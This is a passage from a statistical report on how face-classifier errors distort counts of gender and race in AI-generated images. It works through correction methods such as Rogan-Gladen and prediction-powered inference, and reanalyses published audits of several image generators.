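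DeepFace's difficulty recognising women does not extend to every generator, though. In Balestri's audit, it labelled 93.7 percent of the people in Gemini's images as women. Unless DeepFace labels men as women more often than it labels women correctly, it must have recognised at least 93.7 percent of the women in those images. An error rate from one generator is therefore a poor guide to another, and an auditor should measure it separately for each.

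### Can the prompt stand in for the truth?

The shortcut has two weaknesses, which bias the measured accuracy in opposite directions. The generator may draw someone who doesn't match the prompt, so a classifier that reads the face correctly appears to be wrong. It may also exaggerate what the prompt asked for, for example by drawing a woman with long hair and heavy make-up, who is easier to classify than the women it draws from the gender-neutral prompts used in a real audit. The classifier then appears more accurate than it would be in that audit.

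Gaintseva and colleagues also compared prompts with labels, but they used the match rate to measure how well the generators follow instructions. For prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor", CLIP's label matched the requested gender in 99 to 100 percent of the images from three unmodified generators. When the prompt named a race, the label matched in 89 percent of SDXL's images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* calculated the same quantity, the share of faces whose label matches the prompt, but treated it as the accuracy of the classifiers. The first interpretation works only if the classifier makes no mistakes, and the second only if the generator always produces what the prompt requested.

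A rough test is to compare a classifier's accuracy on images from prompts that name the gender with its accuracy on images from prompts that don't. In the multi-person study, where the prompts named the gender, FairFace was 99.7 percent accurate on gender and CLIP 99.9 percent. On the neutral prompts of Lyu and colleagues, measured against human labels, FairFace was 95.8 percent accurate and CLIP 95.5 percent. The true gap is probably wider, because women made up only about 27 percent of the clear images in that study and all the tools were less accurate on women. If women and men had equal weight, as they roughly do in the multi-person study, FairFace would be about 93.5 percent accurate on the neutral prompts and CLIP about 93.8 percent. That is an error rate of more than 6 percent, compared with well under 1 percent when the prompt names the gender.

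We would expect this if generators exaggerate, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two studies used different generators. FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are newer than SDXL and Dreamlike, and may simply draw clearer faces. Doh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing faces from the same generator. FairFace recognised every "attractive" woman from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as female, but only 91.3 percent of the unhappy ones. In the newer model's pictures, the unhappy women tend to look older and less groomed, and to wear no make-up. The classifiers seem to rely on youth and grooming to recognise a woman, so they should also struggle when a neutral prompt produces a tired, middle-aged nurse.

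For race, the shortcut may sometimes have the opposite effect and make a classifier look worse than it is. When Wei and colleagues requested White faces, human raters recognised only 89 percent of the results as White, so some of those faces presumably didn't look White to anyone. The researchers also noticed that two of the generators, Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, drew Indian people who closely resembled Latino people. If a classifier labels such a face Latino, the label fits the face's appearance, but the test counts it as an error.

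A proper test would use one generator and two sets of prompts, such as "a nurse" and "a Black nurse". People would label the faces from both sets, and the researcher would compare the classifier's recall for Black faces between them. None of these studies did this, perhaps partly because some groups are too rare in the output of neutral prompts. Gemini labelled only 172 of the 15,000 images that Imagen 4 Fast produced for Mucher and colleagues as Black. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would contain three or four Black faces, and finding 100 would require looking through nearly 9,000 images. Checking the 172 images by hand would take about an hour, but it would reveal only the faces that Gemini wrongly labelled Black. Finding any Black faces that it labelled as something else would also require a large random sample of the other 14,828 images.

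## How much does an error move the count, and can it be corrected?

A classifier that gets 95 percent of its labels right can still nearly double the counted share of a small group. The size of the error depends on the classifier's false positive and false negative rates and on the group's true share. A researcher who knows both rates can therefore calculate the true share from the count, but reliable error rates are hard to get.

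### What mislabelled faces do to a share

Suppose a share p of the faces in a set belongs to some group. The classifier labels a share r of those faces correctly, which is its recall for the group. It also puts a share f of everyone else's faces into the group by mistake. Call f the false-label rate. Then:

counted share = p × r + (1 − p) × f

The first term covers the group's faces that were labeled correctly, and the second covers other faces that were mislabeled as the group's.

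In An and Kwak's count of brand images on Instagram, Face++ labelled 16.8 percent of the faces Asian, while the rescaled census share was 5.6 percent. Suppose the true share in the images was also 5.6 percent, and take two hypothetical error rates: Face++ recognised 90 percent of Asian faces and labelled 5 percent of the other faces Asian. It would then label 0.056 × 0.90 + 0.944 × 0.05, or 9.8 percent, of all faces Asian, and almost half of those labels would be wrong. To reach 16.8 percent with the same recall, Face++ would have to label 12.5 percent of the other faces Asian.

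With the same two error rates, the count changes as follows for groups of different sizes.

| True share | Counted share | Counted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 5.6% | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| 14.4% | 17.2% | 1.2 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.91 |

The count inflates the smallest groups' shares most, because nearly all the faces belong to other groups and can be mislabelled into the small ones. A group that never appears would still have a counted share of 5 percent. The errors cancel when the true share equals f / (f + 1 − r), which is one-third here. In the invented advertisements from the start of this report, only 1 percent of the other faces were labelled Black and 20 percent of the Black faces were labelled something else, so the errors would cancel at a share of about 5 percent. Black people made up more than that, so the count understated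 their share.

When the classifier is about equally accurate on two groups, its errors pull the count towards an even split. Teo and colleagues showed this by sampling photographs in known proportions and sorting them with a hair-colour classifier, which was right about 88 percent of the time for both groups. When the larger group made up 90 percent of the photographs, it made up 80.3 percent of the classifier's count. When the groups were equal, each made up exactly 50 percent of the count. A very skewed generator can therefore look much less skewed than it is.

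Counting more images doesn't correct the count, since the number of images does not appear in the formula. In the hypothetical Asian example, a count of 100 faces has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 16 percent, which includes the true share of 5.6 percent. With 10,000 faces, the interval narrows to 9.2 to 10.3 percent, which excludes the true share.

The formula also predicts real counts well. Teo and colleagues used CLIP to label gender in the Stable Diffusion images that online workers had already labelled. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP's recall was 99.8 percent for women and 97.5 percent for men, so its false-label rate for women, the share of men it labelled as women, was 2.5 percent. The table compares the share of women according to the workers, the share the formula predicts CLIP will report, and the share CLIP reported.

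| Prompt ending | Workers | Predicted | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.5% | 24.1% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 28.0% | 27.7% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.8% | 55.6% |

CLIP counted too many women for every prompt, and the excess was largest where women were rarest.

### What missed faces do

Missed faces change the shares only if the detector misses a larger fraction of some groups than of others. Suppose two groups are equally common, and the detector finds 99 percent of the faces in one and 90 percent in the other. The first group then makes up 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52.4 percent, of the detected faces, and the second makes up 47.6 percent. If the detector missed 40 percent of each group, the shares would still be equal, but the count would include far fewer faces.

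The gaps that Moussi and colleagues measured between ethnic groups would change the count modestly. If Black people made up 15 percent of the faces, and the detector found 85 percent of their faces and 90 percent of everyone else's, their share of the count would be 14.3 percent before any labelling errors. A confidence filter that removes mostly one group's faces can distort the count more.

### Working backwards from the count

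Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

true share = (counted share − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for decades, because medical tests also mislabel some people. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment now named after them. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, calls the same formula "adjusted count." In the hypothetical Asian example, it corrects the counted 9.8 percent to (0.098 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.6 percent.

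Teo and colleagues brought the correction to image generators in 2023 under the name CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. Its central estimate has the same form as Rogan and Gladen's. One of their tests used StyleGAN2, an older generator that produces faces without a prompt, trained in this case on celebrity portraits. Online workers labelled about 9,000 of its images, and 64.2 percent showed women. A small classifier called ResNet-18, with a recall of 94.7 percent for women and 98.3 percent for men, counted 61.0 percent. The correction is:

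(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638

This is within half a point of the workers' figure. The paper gives the classifier's original error as 4.98 percent of the true share, which is about 3 percentage points in a face count. Relative errors also look worse for small groups. CLIP's largest error on Stable Diffusion, 9.14 percent, was a difference of only 1.7 points.

VGG-16, a weaker classifier, produced a more serious error on the same images. It recognised 80.1 percent of the women and 91.9 percent of the men, and counted 53.2 percent women, so a clearly skewed generator looked almost balanced. Teo and colleagues report a corrected figure of 63.6 percent. Their formula gives 62.6 percent with their published recalls, but both figures are far closer to the true share than the raw count is.

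Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with black-box shift estimation, an existing method for estimating how common each group is in new data, and found CLEAM much more accurate. But the standard version of the older method also inverts the classifier's error rates, so it should give the same answer from the same inputs. They explain in their supplement that they put the older method's weights into their own algorithm in place of the recalls, which is not how the older method normally works. CLEAM's good results are therefore evidence for correcting the count, but not for preferring CLEAM to the older method.

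With more than two groups, each counted number is a sum over all the true groups, so the researcher has one equation per label. The invented advertisements had 1,035 labelled faces, of which the classifier labelled 805 White, 117 Black and 113 Asian. Using the confusion matrix for those faces, and writing W, B and A for the true numbers:

805 = 0.970 W + 0.148 B + 0.090 A

117 = 0.010 W + 0.800 B + 0.010 A

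113 = 0.020 W + 0.052 B + 0.900 A

The solution is 800 White, 135 Black and 100 Asian faces, apart from rounding. This raises the Black share from 11.3 to 13.0 percent, but the true share in the advertisements was 15 percent. The rest of the gap comes from missed faces, which the confusion matrix does not cover. The tally included 75 percent of the Black faces, 89 percent of the White faces and 83 percent of the Asian faces. Dividing the three corrected counts by these rates gives 900, 180 and 120, the original totals for White, Black and Asian faces. In this example, missed faces account for slightly more than half of the error in the Black share.

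### Comparing two counts

Many studies care less about a share than about a difference, such as the change from one year to the next. If the error rates stay the same, the false labels mostly cancel:

difference in counted shares = (r − f) × difference in true shares

If recall (r) and the false-label rate (f) stay constant and r is greater than f, the count gets the direction of a change right but understates its size. Hartmann and colleagues found that the share of advertisements with a Black model rose from 6.7 to 9.7 percent after May 2020. If recall was 80 percent and the false-label rate 2 percent in both periods, the true rise was about 3.8 percentage points rather than 3.0.

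An error that affects two generators equally mostly drops out of a comparison between them, which weakens one of the main claims by Teo and colleagues. They doubt several reported improvements in the fairness of generators because the improvements, at 0.32 to 2.35 percent, are smaller than the 4.98 percent error they found in a count. But in their own reanalysis of one bias-reduction method, correcting the error barely changed the measured improvement. The method lowered the larger gender's share by 4.7 points in the raw counts, from 72.7 to 68.0 percent, and by 4.8 points after correction.

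The errors do not cancel if the classifier is more accurate on one set of images than on the other. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace correctly classified 51.1 percent of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 76.5 percent of those from version 3.5 Medium, and nearly all the men from both. If women made up 45 percent of the faces from the older model and 40 percent of those from the newer one, DeepFace would count about 23 and 31 percent, an apparent rise of 8 points when the true share fell by 5. Correcting both counts with the recall measured on the older model would give 45 and 60 percent, nearly doubling the apparent rise to 15 points.

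*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in language models that grade other models' answers. It compared two models on biology questions, and the grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with one set of error rates, the result confidently favoured the wrong model. The correction magnifies any mismatch in the error rates in proportion to 1 / (r − f), so it does most harm when the classifier is poor. In one simulation, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. An auditor who compares two generators should therefore measure the error rates on each.

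### When the correction fails

Few audits measure their own error rates, so the most common problem is reliance on borrowed ones. Borrowing worked for Teo and colleagues, whose classifiers had nearly the same recall on real and generated faces, with a difference of less than 2 points. But their main tests were unusually favourable because both the classifiers and the generators were trained on celebrity portraits.

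Correction works less well when the error rates come from easier images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports that FairFace was 99.7 percent accurate on gender when the prompts named the gender. On images from the neutral prompts of Lyu and colleagues, FairFace correctly classified 88 percent of women and 99 percent of men. If women made up 30 percent of the faces from such prompts, FairFace would count 27.1 percent. A correction based on the 99.7 percent figure would give 27.0 percent, which would look more careful but still be about 3 points too low.

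Correcting a count with the wrong error rates can give an impossible share. Gemini labelled 172 of Mucher and colleagues' 15,000 portraits as Black, or 1.1 percent. If an auditor assumed a recall of 80 percent and a false-label rate of 2 percent, the corrected share would be minus 1.1 percent. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that an impossible result can mean that the error rates don't apply to the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the Rogan-Gladen formula to estimate how often reviewers make similar comments, sets negative results to zero. This makes the share possible, but it can hide evidence that the error rates don't apply.

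The error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty can be larger than the sampling error. If the count covers n faces, and people have labelled m₁ faces inside the group and m₀ outside it, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

Edwards and colleagues use the example of an East African health survey in which 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no infections to nearly 10 percent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Face counts have the same weakness when the group being counted is small. To correct such a count, the researcher needs to check many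 faces outside the group, since those produce most of the false labels.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the formula for treating the error rates as certain. The criticism fits common practice better than the original method, because Rogan and Gladen also provided a variance for estimated rates. But it does apply to CLEAM, because the interval that Teo and colleagues report for StyleGAN2, 62.9 to 64.6 percent, is calculated as if the recalls were exact. If the recalls had been estimated from 100 women and 100 men, their uncertainty alone would add a margin of about 3 points either way, as large as the error that the correction removed. A simple remedy is to resample both the counted and the hand-labelled images many times and repeat the correction each time, as *AuAu* does.

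The formula fails when r equals f, because the classifier then assigns the label equally often inside and outside the group. It is also unstable when the two rates are close. Suppose a set contains only Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and a classifier labels 40 percent of the Latino faces and 30 percent of the Middle Eastern faces as Latino. A one-point change in the share labeled Latino would move the corrected share by ten points. With 1,000 faces, the usual 3-point margin of error would become 30 points. A larger confusion matrix has the same problem when two groups have nearly the same pattern of labels, which makes the matrix nearly singular. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by merging Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces.

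When the count is zero, no correction can recover a central estimate of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, reached this conclusion about a batch that produced no alarms. A researcher who knows the recall can still set an upper limit, however. DeepFace labelled none of Balestri's 1,600 Gemini images Black. If it recognises 80 percent of Black faces in such images, the true share is probably below 0.23 percent. If it recognises only 10 percent, the limit is 1.9 percent.

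None of these corrections can account for missed faces unless the researcher also knows how many were missed in each group. Even a perfect confusion matrix for the detected faces would not supply those numbers.

### Labelling a random sample by hand

A researcher can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of the same images. The simplest version of this method starts with the classifier's share and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample:

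estimate = machine share in the unlabelled images + (human share − machine share) in the sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general framework of this kind. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the classifier errs. A bad classifier widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

In an invented example, an auditor has 10,000 generated images, each showing one person. People label 500 chosen at random and find 160 women, or 32 percent. A classifier labels 110 of those women correctly and mislabels 5 of the 340 men as women, so it counts 115 women, or 23 percent. It labels 24 percent of the other 9,500 images as women. Margins of error are for 95 percent confidence.

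| Method | Women | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 24.0% | ±0.9 |
| 500 human labels alone | 32.0% | ±4.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 33.5% | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 33.0% | ±2.9 |

The classifier alone has the narrowest margin of error but is the only method that is badly wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction is hardly more precise than the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the error rates and ignores how many women the human labelers found. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. The auditor would need almost 1,000 human labels to get the same precision from them alone.

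Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this advantage holds in large samples for any imperfect classifier that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using two language models to predict the votes and 10 percent of the human votes for the correction. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful, while those from the best methods were 27 to 30 points wide. The raw machine counts did worst, and in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true figure in 1,000 random splits of the data.

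The language models in that test classified poorly, with r − f between 0.14 and 0.46. ResNet-18 scored 0.93 on the StyleGAN2 faces, so the choice of method matters less for a good gender classifier than it does for race. The best methods in the test also adjust how much weight they give the machine labels, and a useless classifier gets a weight near zero. In the invented audit above, this adjustment would reduce the margin only from 2.9 to 2.8 points.

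A classifier's confidence scores can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can affect the precision of such corrections. A simple tally counts a face scored 51 percent White and 49 percent Latino the same as one scored 99 percent White, even though the first label is less certain.

Random sampling is inefficient for rare groups, but an auditor can sample some images more heavily than others if each image's chance of selection is known and the image is weighted by the inverse of that chance. For the 15,000 portraits by Mucher and colleagues, people could check all 172 that Gemini labelled Black and a random 600 of the rest. Suppose they confirmed 152 of the 172 and found 3 more Black faces among the 600. Each of those 3 would represent about 25 portraits, so the estimate would be 226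 Black faces, or 1.5 percent. Almost all the uncertainty would come from those 3 faces, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 percent. Checking more of the portraits that Gemini did not label Black would narrow this range.

The auditor's sample can correct for missed faces only if it consists of whole images, including any that the software rejected, and people mark every face in them. People who label only the faces the detector found will never see the ones it missed. The auditor can then correct for missed faces and labelling errors together by comparing the human and machine totals for each group in each image.

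All of this assumes that the human labels are right. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) simulates human labels that are 85 to 95 percent accurate and predicts substantial bias from the standard corrections. This is a minor concern for gender, since people rarely disagree about a clearly visible face. But when the task is to distinguish White from Latino faces, the correction would replace the classifier's judgement with the annotators', and another pair of annotators might produce a different share.

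### How large would the error have to be?

For most published counts, nobody has hand-labelled a suitable sample, and the images may no longer be available. A reader can still calculate how inaccurate the classifier would have to be to produce the finding by itself. If a group's counted share is below its reference share, and the classifier never labels anyone else as a member, a recall equal to the counted share divided by the reference share would explain the whole gap. Any false labels would add to the count, so recall would have to be even lower.

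| Finding | Reference share | Recall that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown: 23.6% women, Stable Diffusion | 50% | 47% |
| *The Face of Persuasion*: 36% women, real advertisements | 50% | 72% |
| Hartmann and colleagues: 7.2% Black, web advertisements | 12.4% | 58% |
| An and Kwak: 8.9% Black, Instagram | 14.4% | 62% |

Gupta and Brown's count of 76.4 percent men could have come from an even split if DeepFace, the classifier they used, recognised only 47 percent of the women. They argue that such a large and consistent error is implausible, but DeepFace recognised only 51 percent of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the test by Doh and colleagues. Their hand check is better evidence against such an error. One of them labelled 50 random images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If the true split were even, DeepFace would have mislabelled about 13 of the 50, and the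 chance of finding two or fewer errors would be less than one in 20,000. Two errors in 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 percent. Even at that rate, and with every error a woman labelled as a man, about 63 percent of the people would still be men. The male skew is therefore real if the reviewer's labels are right, though it could be much smaller than reported. The check covers all the models together, so it can't rule out a larger error for one of them.

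The male majority in *The Face of Persuasion* is less certain. DeepFace would need to label only 28 percent of the women in the advertisements as men to turn an even split into 64 percent men. It mislabelled a larger share of the women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a slightly smaller share of those generated by version 3.5 Medium. Its recall for women could be higher on real advertisements, but showing this would require a hand-labelled sample.

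The 85 percent overall accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for Clarifai doesn't settle their case either, because the case depends on recall for Black faces, which can't be worked out from the overall figure. If Black people made up 12.4 percent of the faces and Clarifai recognised 58 percent of them, the ones it missed would be only 5 percent of all faces, well within the 15 percent error rate.

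When a researcher knows the error rates only roughly, they can correct the count using a range for each rate. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machinery, does this with false-positive rates of 5 to 10 percent for easy recordings and 15 to 30 percent for the most difficult. A face count could likewise use separate ranges for portraits and crowd scenes. For the web advertisements, a recall of 70 to 95 percent and a false-label rate of 0 to 3 percent would put the true Black share between 4.6 and 10.3 percent. Black people would be underrepresented throughout that range, so a critic who disputed the underrepresentation would have to argue that recall was below 70 percent.

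An and Kwak's Asian share could reach 16.8 percent if Face++ mislabelled an average of 12.5 percent of the other faces, but error would also have to explain the White and Black shares. If the true shares matched the census, error lowered the White share from 80 to 74.2 percent and the Black share from 14.4 to 8.9 percent. Face++ would have had to give another label to at least 38 percent of the Black faces, compared with about 7 percent of the White ones. In the test on 100 celebrities, its error rate for Black faces was at most 21 percent. Error could still account for much of the difference, because brand images are harder than clear celebrity portraits and some Black faces may have been missed instead of mislabelled. To account for all of it, Face++ would have to do much worse on Black faces than the only available test suggests.

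## What have face counts found in generated images?

White people are the largest group in most counts of generated images, with shares as high as 97 percent. Gender skews can be just as strong, but whether they are toward men or women depends on the generator and the prompt. Labelling error is unlikely to explain the near absence of Black people from several generators' images, or the most one-sided gender results. It could explain some subtler findings, including the apparent fall in the White share between real and generated advertisements.

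### Advertisements made from real messages

Each real advertisement in the Hussain corpus comes with a short statement of its message, such as "I should drink this beer because it is as light as feather". Aghazadeh and Kovashka gave these statements to three image generators, DALL-E 3, FLUX and AuraFlow, for *The Face of Persuasion*. In a fourth test, the language model Llama 3 expanded each statement into a detailed description, and AuraFlow generated an advertisement from the description. DeepFace labelled the people in every set. The table gives the results as percentages.

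| | Men | White | Latino | Middle Eastern | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real advertisements | 64 | 73 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| FLUX | 59 | 56 | 11 | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 75 | 60 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| AuraFlow | 84 | 70 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| AuraFlow, expanded prompts | 62 | 43 | 8 | 3 | 26 | 18 |

Aghazadeh and Kovashka conclude that the generators reduce the skew toward White people. But many of the faces that make FLUX's and DALL-E 3's advertisements seem more diverse are labelled Latino or Middle Eastern, and these are hard to tell apart from White faces. White, Latino and Middle Eastern people together make up 78 percent of the people in the real advertisements, 71 percent in FLUX's, 76 percent in DALL-E 3's and 78 percent in AuraFlow's. Labelling error could therefore produce most of the apparent fall in the White share. The scarcity of Black people in DALL-E 3's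 advertisements is harder to attribute to labelling error, since DeepFace would have to miss about five in six of them to turn 13 percent into 2.

Expanded prompts made a much larger difference. With the same generator and classifier, they reduced the combined share of the three groups from 78 to 54 percent and the male share from 84 to 62 percent. Llama 3 may have specified people's race or gender in some descriptions, as the language model that rewrote DALL-E 3's prompts often did.

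The gender differences between the real and generated sets are less certain. DeepFace's errors could easily produce a gap of 5 points, as for FLUX. They could explain the gap for AuraFlow's plain prompts only if DeepFace were less than half as likely to recognise a woman in those images as in the real advertisements. That seems unlikely, although DeepFace has failed to recognise half of the women in another generator's images.

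As with the real advertisements, the samples for single topics seem too small to use. The percentages for AuraFlow's human rights advertisements are consistent with a sample of eight people, and those for DALL-E 3's self-esteem advertisements with a sample of four. DALL-E 3's human rights advertisements are listed as 0 percent men and 0 percent of every race, so DeepFace presumably found no faces in them. The overall shares come from more faces, at least for DALL-E 3, because its figure of 74.98 percent requires a sample of at least 1,000 if it is a simple proportion.

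With expanded prompts, the figures for human rights are consistent with a total of 91 people instead of eight. Llama 3's descriptions seem to have added people to advertisements that would otherwise have shown none. Comparing the real and generated counts is therefore not a comparison of the same advertisements with and without a generator. A fairer comparison would use only messages whose real and generated versions both show at least one person.

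An advertiser may also generate several versions and publish just one. Aghazadeh and Kovashka tested what happens when a model makes that choice. They made pairs of advertisements that differed only in the race or gender of the central person, then asked models which was more persuasive. If race made no difference, each of the six racial groups would get 16.7 percent of the wins, but with GPT-4o White people got 27.4 percent. If every pairing came up equally often, the White version won about 82 percent of its comparisons. The figure is 66 percent for QwenVL and 55 percent for InternVL, two open models. GPT-4o and InternVL chose women more often, while QwenVL chose men more often. This kind of selection would make White people more common in published advertisements than in the generator's output, unless the White versions won because the edited images looked worse, which is possible if most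 of the original pictures showed White people.

### Two commercial defaults

Balestri found opposite gender skews in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 but nearly the same racial skew. DeepFace, using the RetinaFace detector, labelled 95.9 percent of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images White, and 96.9 percent of those in GPT's. It labelled the rest of Gemini's people Latino (42) or Middle Eastern (23), and the rest of GPT's Black (38), Asian (6) or Latino (6).

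Balestri reports no human check of these labels. Still, if 10 percent of the people in GPT's images had been Black, DeepFace would have had to miss three-quarters of them to label only 2.4 percent as Black. The shortage of Black people is therefore probably real, but some of the people labelled White may look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human coder. Balestri also measured skin colour, after correcting for lighting and masking out features such as the eyes and lips. For the prompt "a person", 71 percent of Gemini's faces were Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with 6 percent of GPT's. DeepFace's race labels barely reflect this difference.

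About 33 of Gemini's faces fell in the two darkest skin types, yet DeepFace labelled none of them Black. Warm light or make-up may have distorted the colour measurement, or DeepFace may have mislabelled the faces. Balestri published the images, so someone could settle the question by looking at them.

Balestri also uses make-up to explain why women had darker measured skin than men, suggesting that blush and warm tones on their cheeks account for part of the gap. Some of the gap probably comes from pooling the two generators, since Gemini drew mostly women and drew darker skin than GPT. Across GPT's prompts, the pattern was slightly reversed. "Someone" gave 72.5 percent women and the lightest average skin, while "an individual" gave 8 percent women and the darkest.

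The gender skews are more reliable. DeepFace tends to label women as men, so this error can't explain why 93.7 percent of Gemini's people were labelled women. It could inflate GPT's male share of 70.6 percent, but the results for the prompt "someone" limit how much. If DeepFace rarely labels men as women, it must have recognised at least 72.5 percent of GPT's women for that prompt. If it recognised women at the same rate for the other prompts, they would make up at most 41 percent of GPT's people overall, so men would still be the majority, though possibly a much smaller one.

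DeepFace also put the average age at 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Neither generator drew many children or old people.

### Eight open models

Among the eight open models that Wei and colleagues tested, one model's skew was a poor guide to another's. The table gives percentages of the 1,000 faces each model produced when asked for a portrait of a person, with no emotion specified. The last column gives the share of young Black women expected if age, gender and race were unrelated within each model's output. "Young" means under 40.

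| | Women | Black | Young Black women | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 36.0 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Proteus | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2 | 13.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| SANA | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunyuan | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Kolors | 46.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 9.3 |

The pooled female share of 42 percent does not show these differences. FairFace, the study's classifier, makes far too few gender errors to produce shares as extreme as 3 or 95 percent. The race results vary as much. Proteus, SANA and Kolors generated mostly White people, while about 90 percent of Hunyuan's faces were Asian. FairFace found almost no Black people in the images from four of the models, and error could explain this only if it had missed nearly all the Black people in those images.

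Wei and colleagues single out young Black women because a model can draw many women and many Black people but few Black women. They report that FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image all drew fewer young Black women than expected. With 1,000 faces per model, chance could explain the shortfalls for FLUX (19 faces instead of 25) and Qwen-Image (17 instead of 21), but it can't easily explain Stable Diffusion's (6 instead of 23). Wan2.1 also has a clear shortfall (64 instead of 93), but Wei and colleagues treat it as the exception because its share of young Black women is higher than they expected from world population figures.

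If classification error alone explained Stable Diffusion's shortfall, FairFace would have to have mislabelled about three-quarters of the young Black women in the model's images. For Wan2.1, the figure would be about a third, which is still high for FairFace but more plausible. People could settle whether error explains the shortfalls by labelling the faces that FairFace classified as Black men, at most a few hundred across the two models.

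All eight models produce mostly young faces, with people under 40 making up between 78.5 and 100 percent of the output. FairFace's age labels are only 73 percent accurate on average, but most errors fall in neighbouring age groups, so they shouldn't create a skew this large. FairFace also labels more than 60 percent of SANA's faces as White, female and aged 10 to 19, but this result is less certain. If FairFace mistakes smooth-skinned women in their early twenties for teenagers, many of those faces could belong in the next age group up.

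Four of the models come from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Wei and colleagues averaged the output of each group and found that the two averages differed far less than individual models within a group did. This comparison exaggerates the similarity between the groups, because averaging four models cancels out many of their differences. In a fairer comparison of models in pairs, the female share differs by an average of 37 percentage points between a Western and a Chinese model, 49 between two Western models and 35 between two Chinese ones. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that a model's origin explains little still holds for gender, but by a much smaller margin.

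Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the faces as well as their expressions. Averaged over the eight models, the White share rose from 49.0 percent with no emotion to 81.4 percent with "disgusted", and the Asian share fell from 26.3 to 2.1 percent. "Surprised" raised the male share from about 58 to 79.5 percent. "Angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 percent.

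FairFace's recall for White faces varied by about 10 points between emotions, too little to explain a 32-point rise. It also labelled at most 2 percent of Asian faces as White, so the fall in the Asian share must be mostly real. The measured recall of 80 percent for disgusted White faces may be too low, since generators don't always draw the race requested. If FairFace recognised only 80 percent of White faces, and labelled other faces White less often than that, it could not have labelled 81.4 percent of all faces White. FairFace might conceivably classify frowning faces as middle-aged, but in the validation test it rarely confused young, middle-aged and old faces for any emotion.

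### Jobs, places and surnames

Most audits from 2023 asked for people in particular jobs. According to a comparison by Mucher and colleagues, Luccioni and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 146 prompts, and Nicoletti and Bass generated 300 for each of 14. Luccioni's team found that men and White people dominated the images from Stable Diffusion and other models. Some early audits did not strictly count faces. Ghosh and Caliskan, for example, measured which images most resembled those generated for "a person", and found that pictures of light-skinned Western men came closest. Most of those generators have since been replaced, so these results are now mainly a baseline for later ones.

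Gupta and Brown continued the work on jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion and 20 occupations, half of which have historically employed mostly men and half mostly women. DeepFace labelled about 95 percent of the people in the historically male occupations as men. In the historically female ones, which include nurse, librarian and hair stylist, it labelled 57.6 percent as men. They call this result more striking than the overall male skew, and report a probability of about 3 in 10²² that it arose by chance.

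That probability accounts for randomness in the images but not for labelling error. DeepFace made two mistakes in Gupta and Brown's hand check of 50 images, about 25 of which would have shown jobs from the second group. If both mistakes were women in those jobs whom DeepFace labelled as men, the error rate there would be about 8 percent, enough to bring the male share down from 57.6 percent to an even split. Gupta and Brown don't report the direction of the mistakes. Labelling error can't plausibly account for the skew in the first group, where DeepFace would have had to mislabel nearly half the images.

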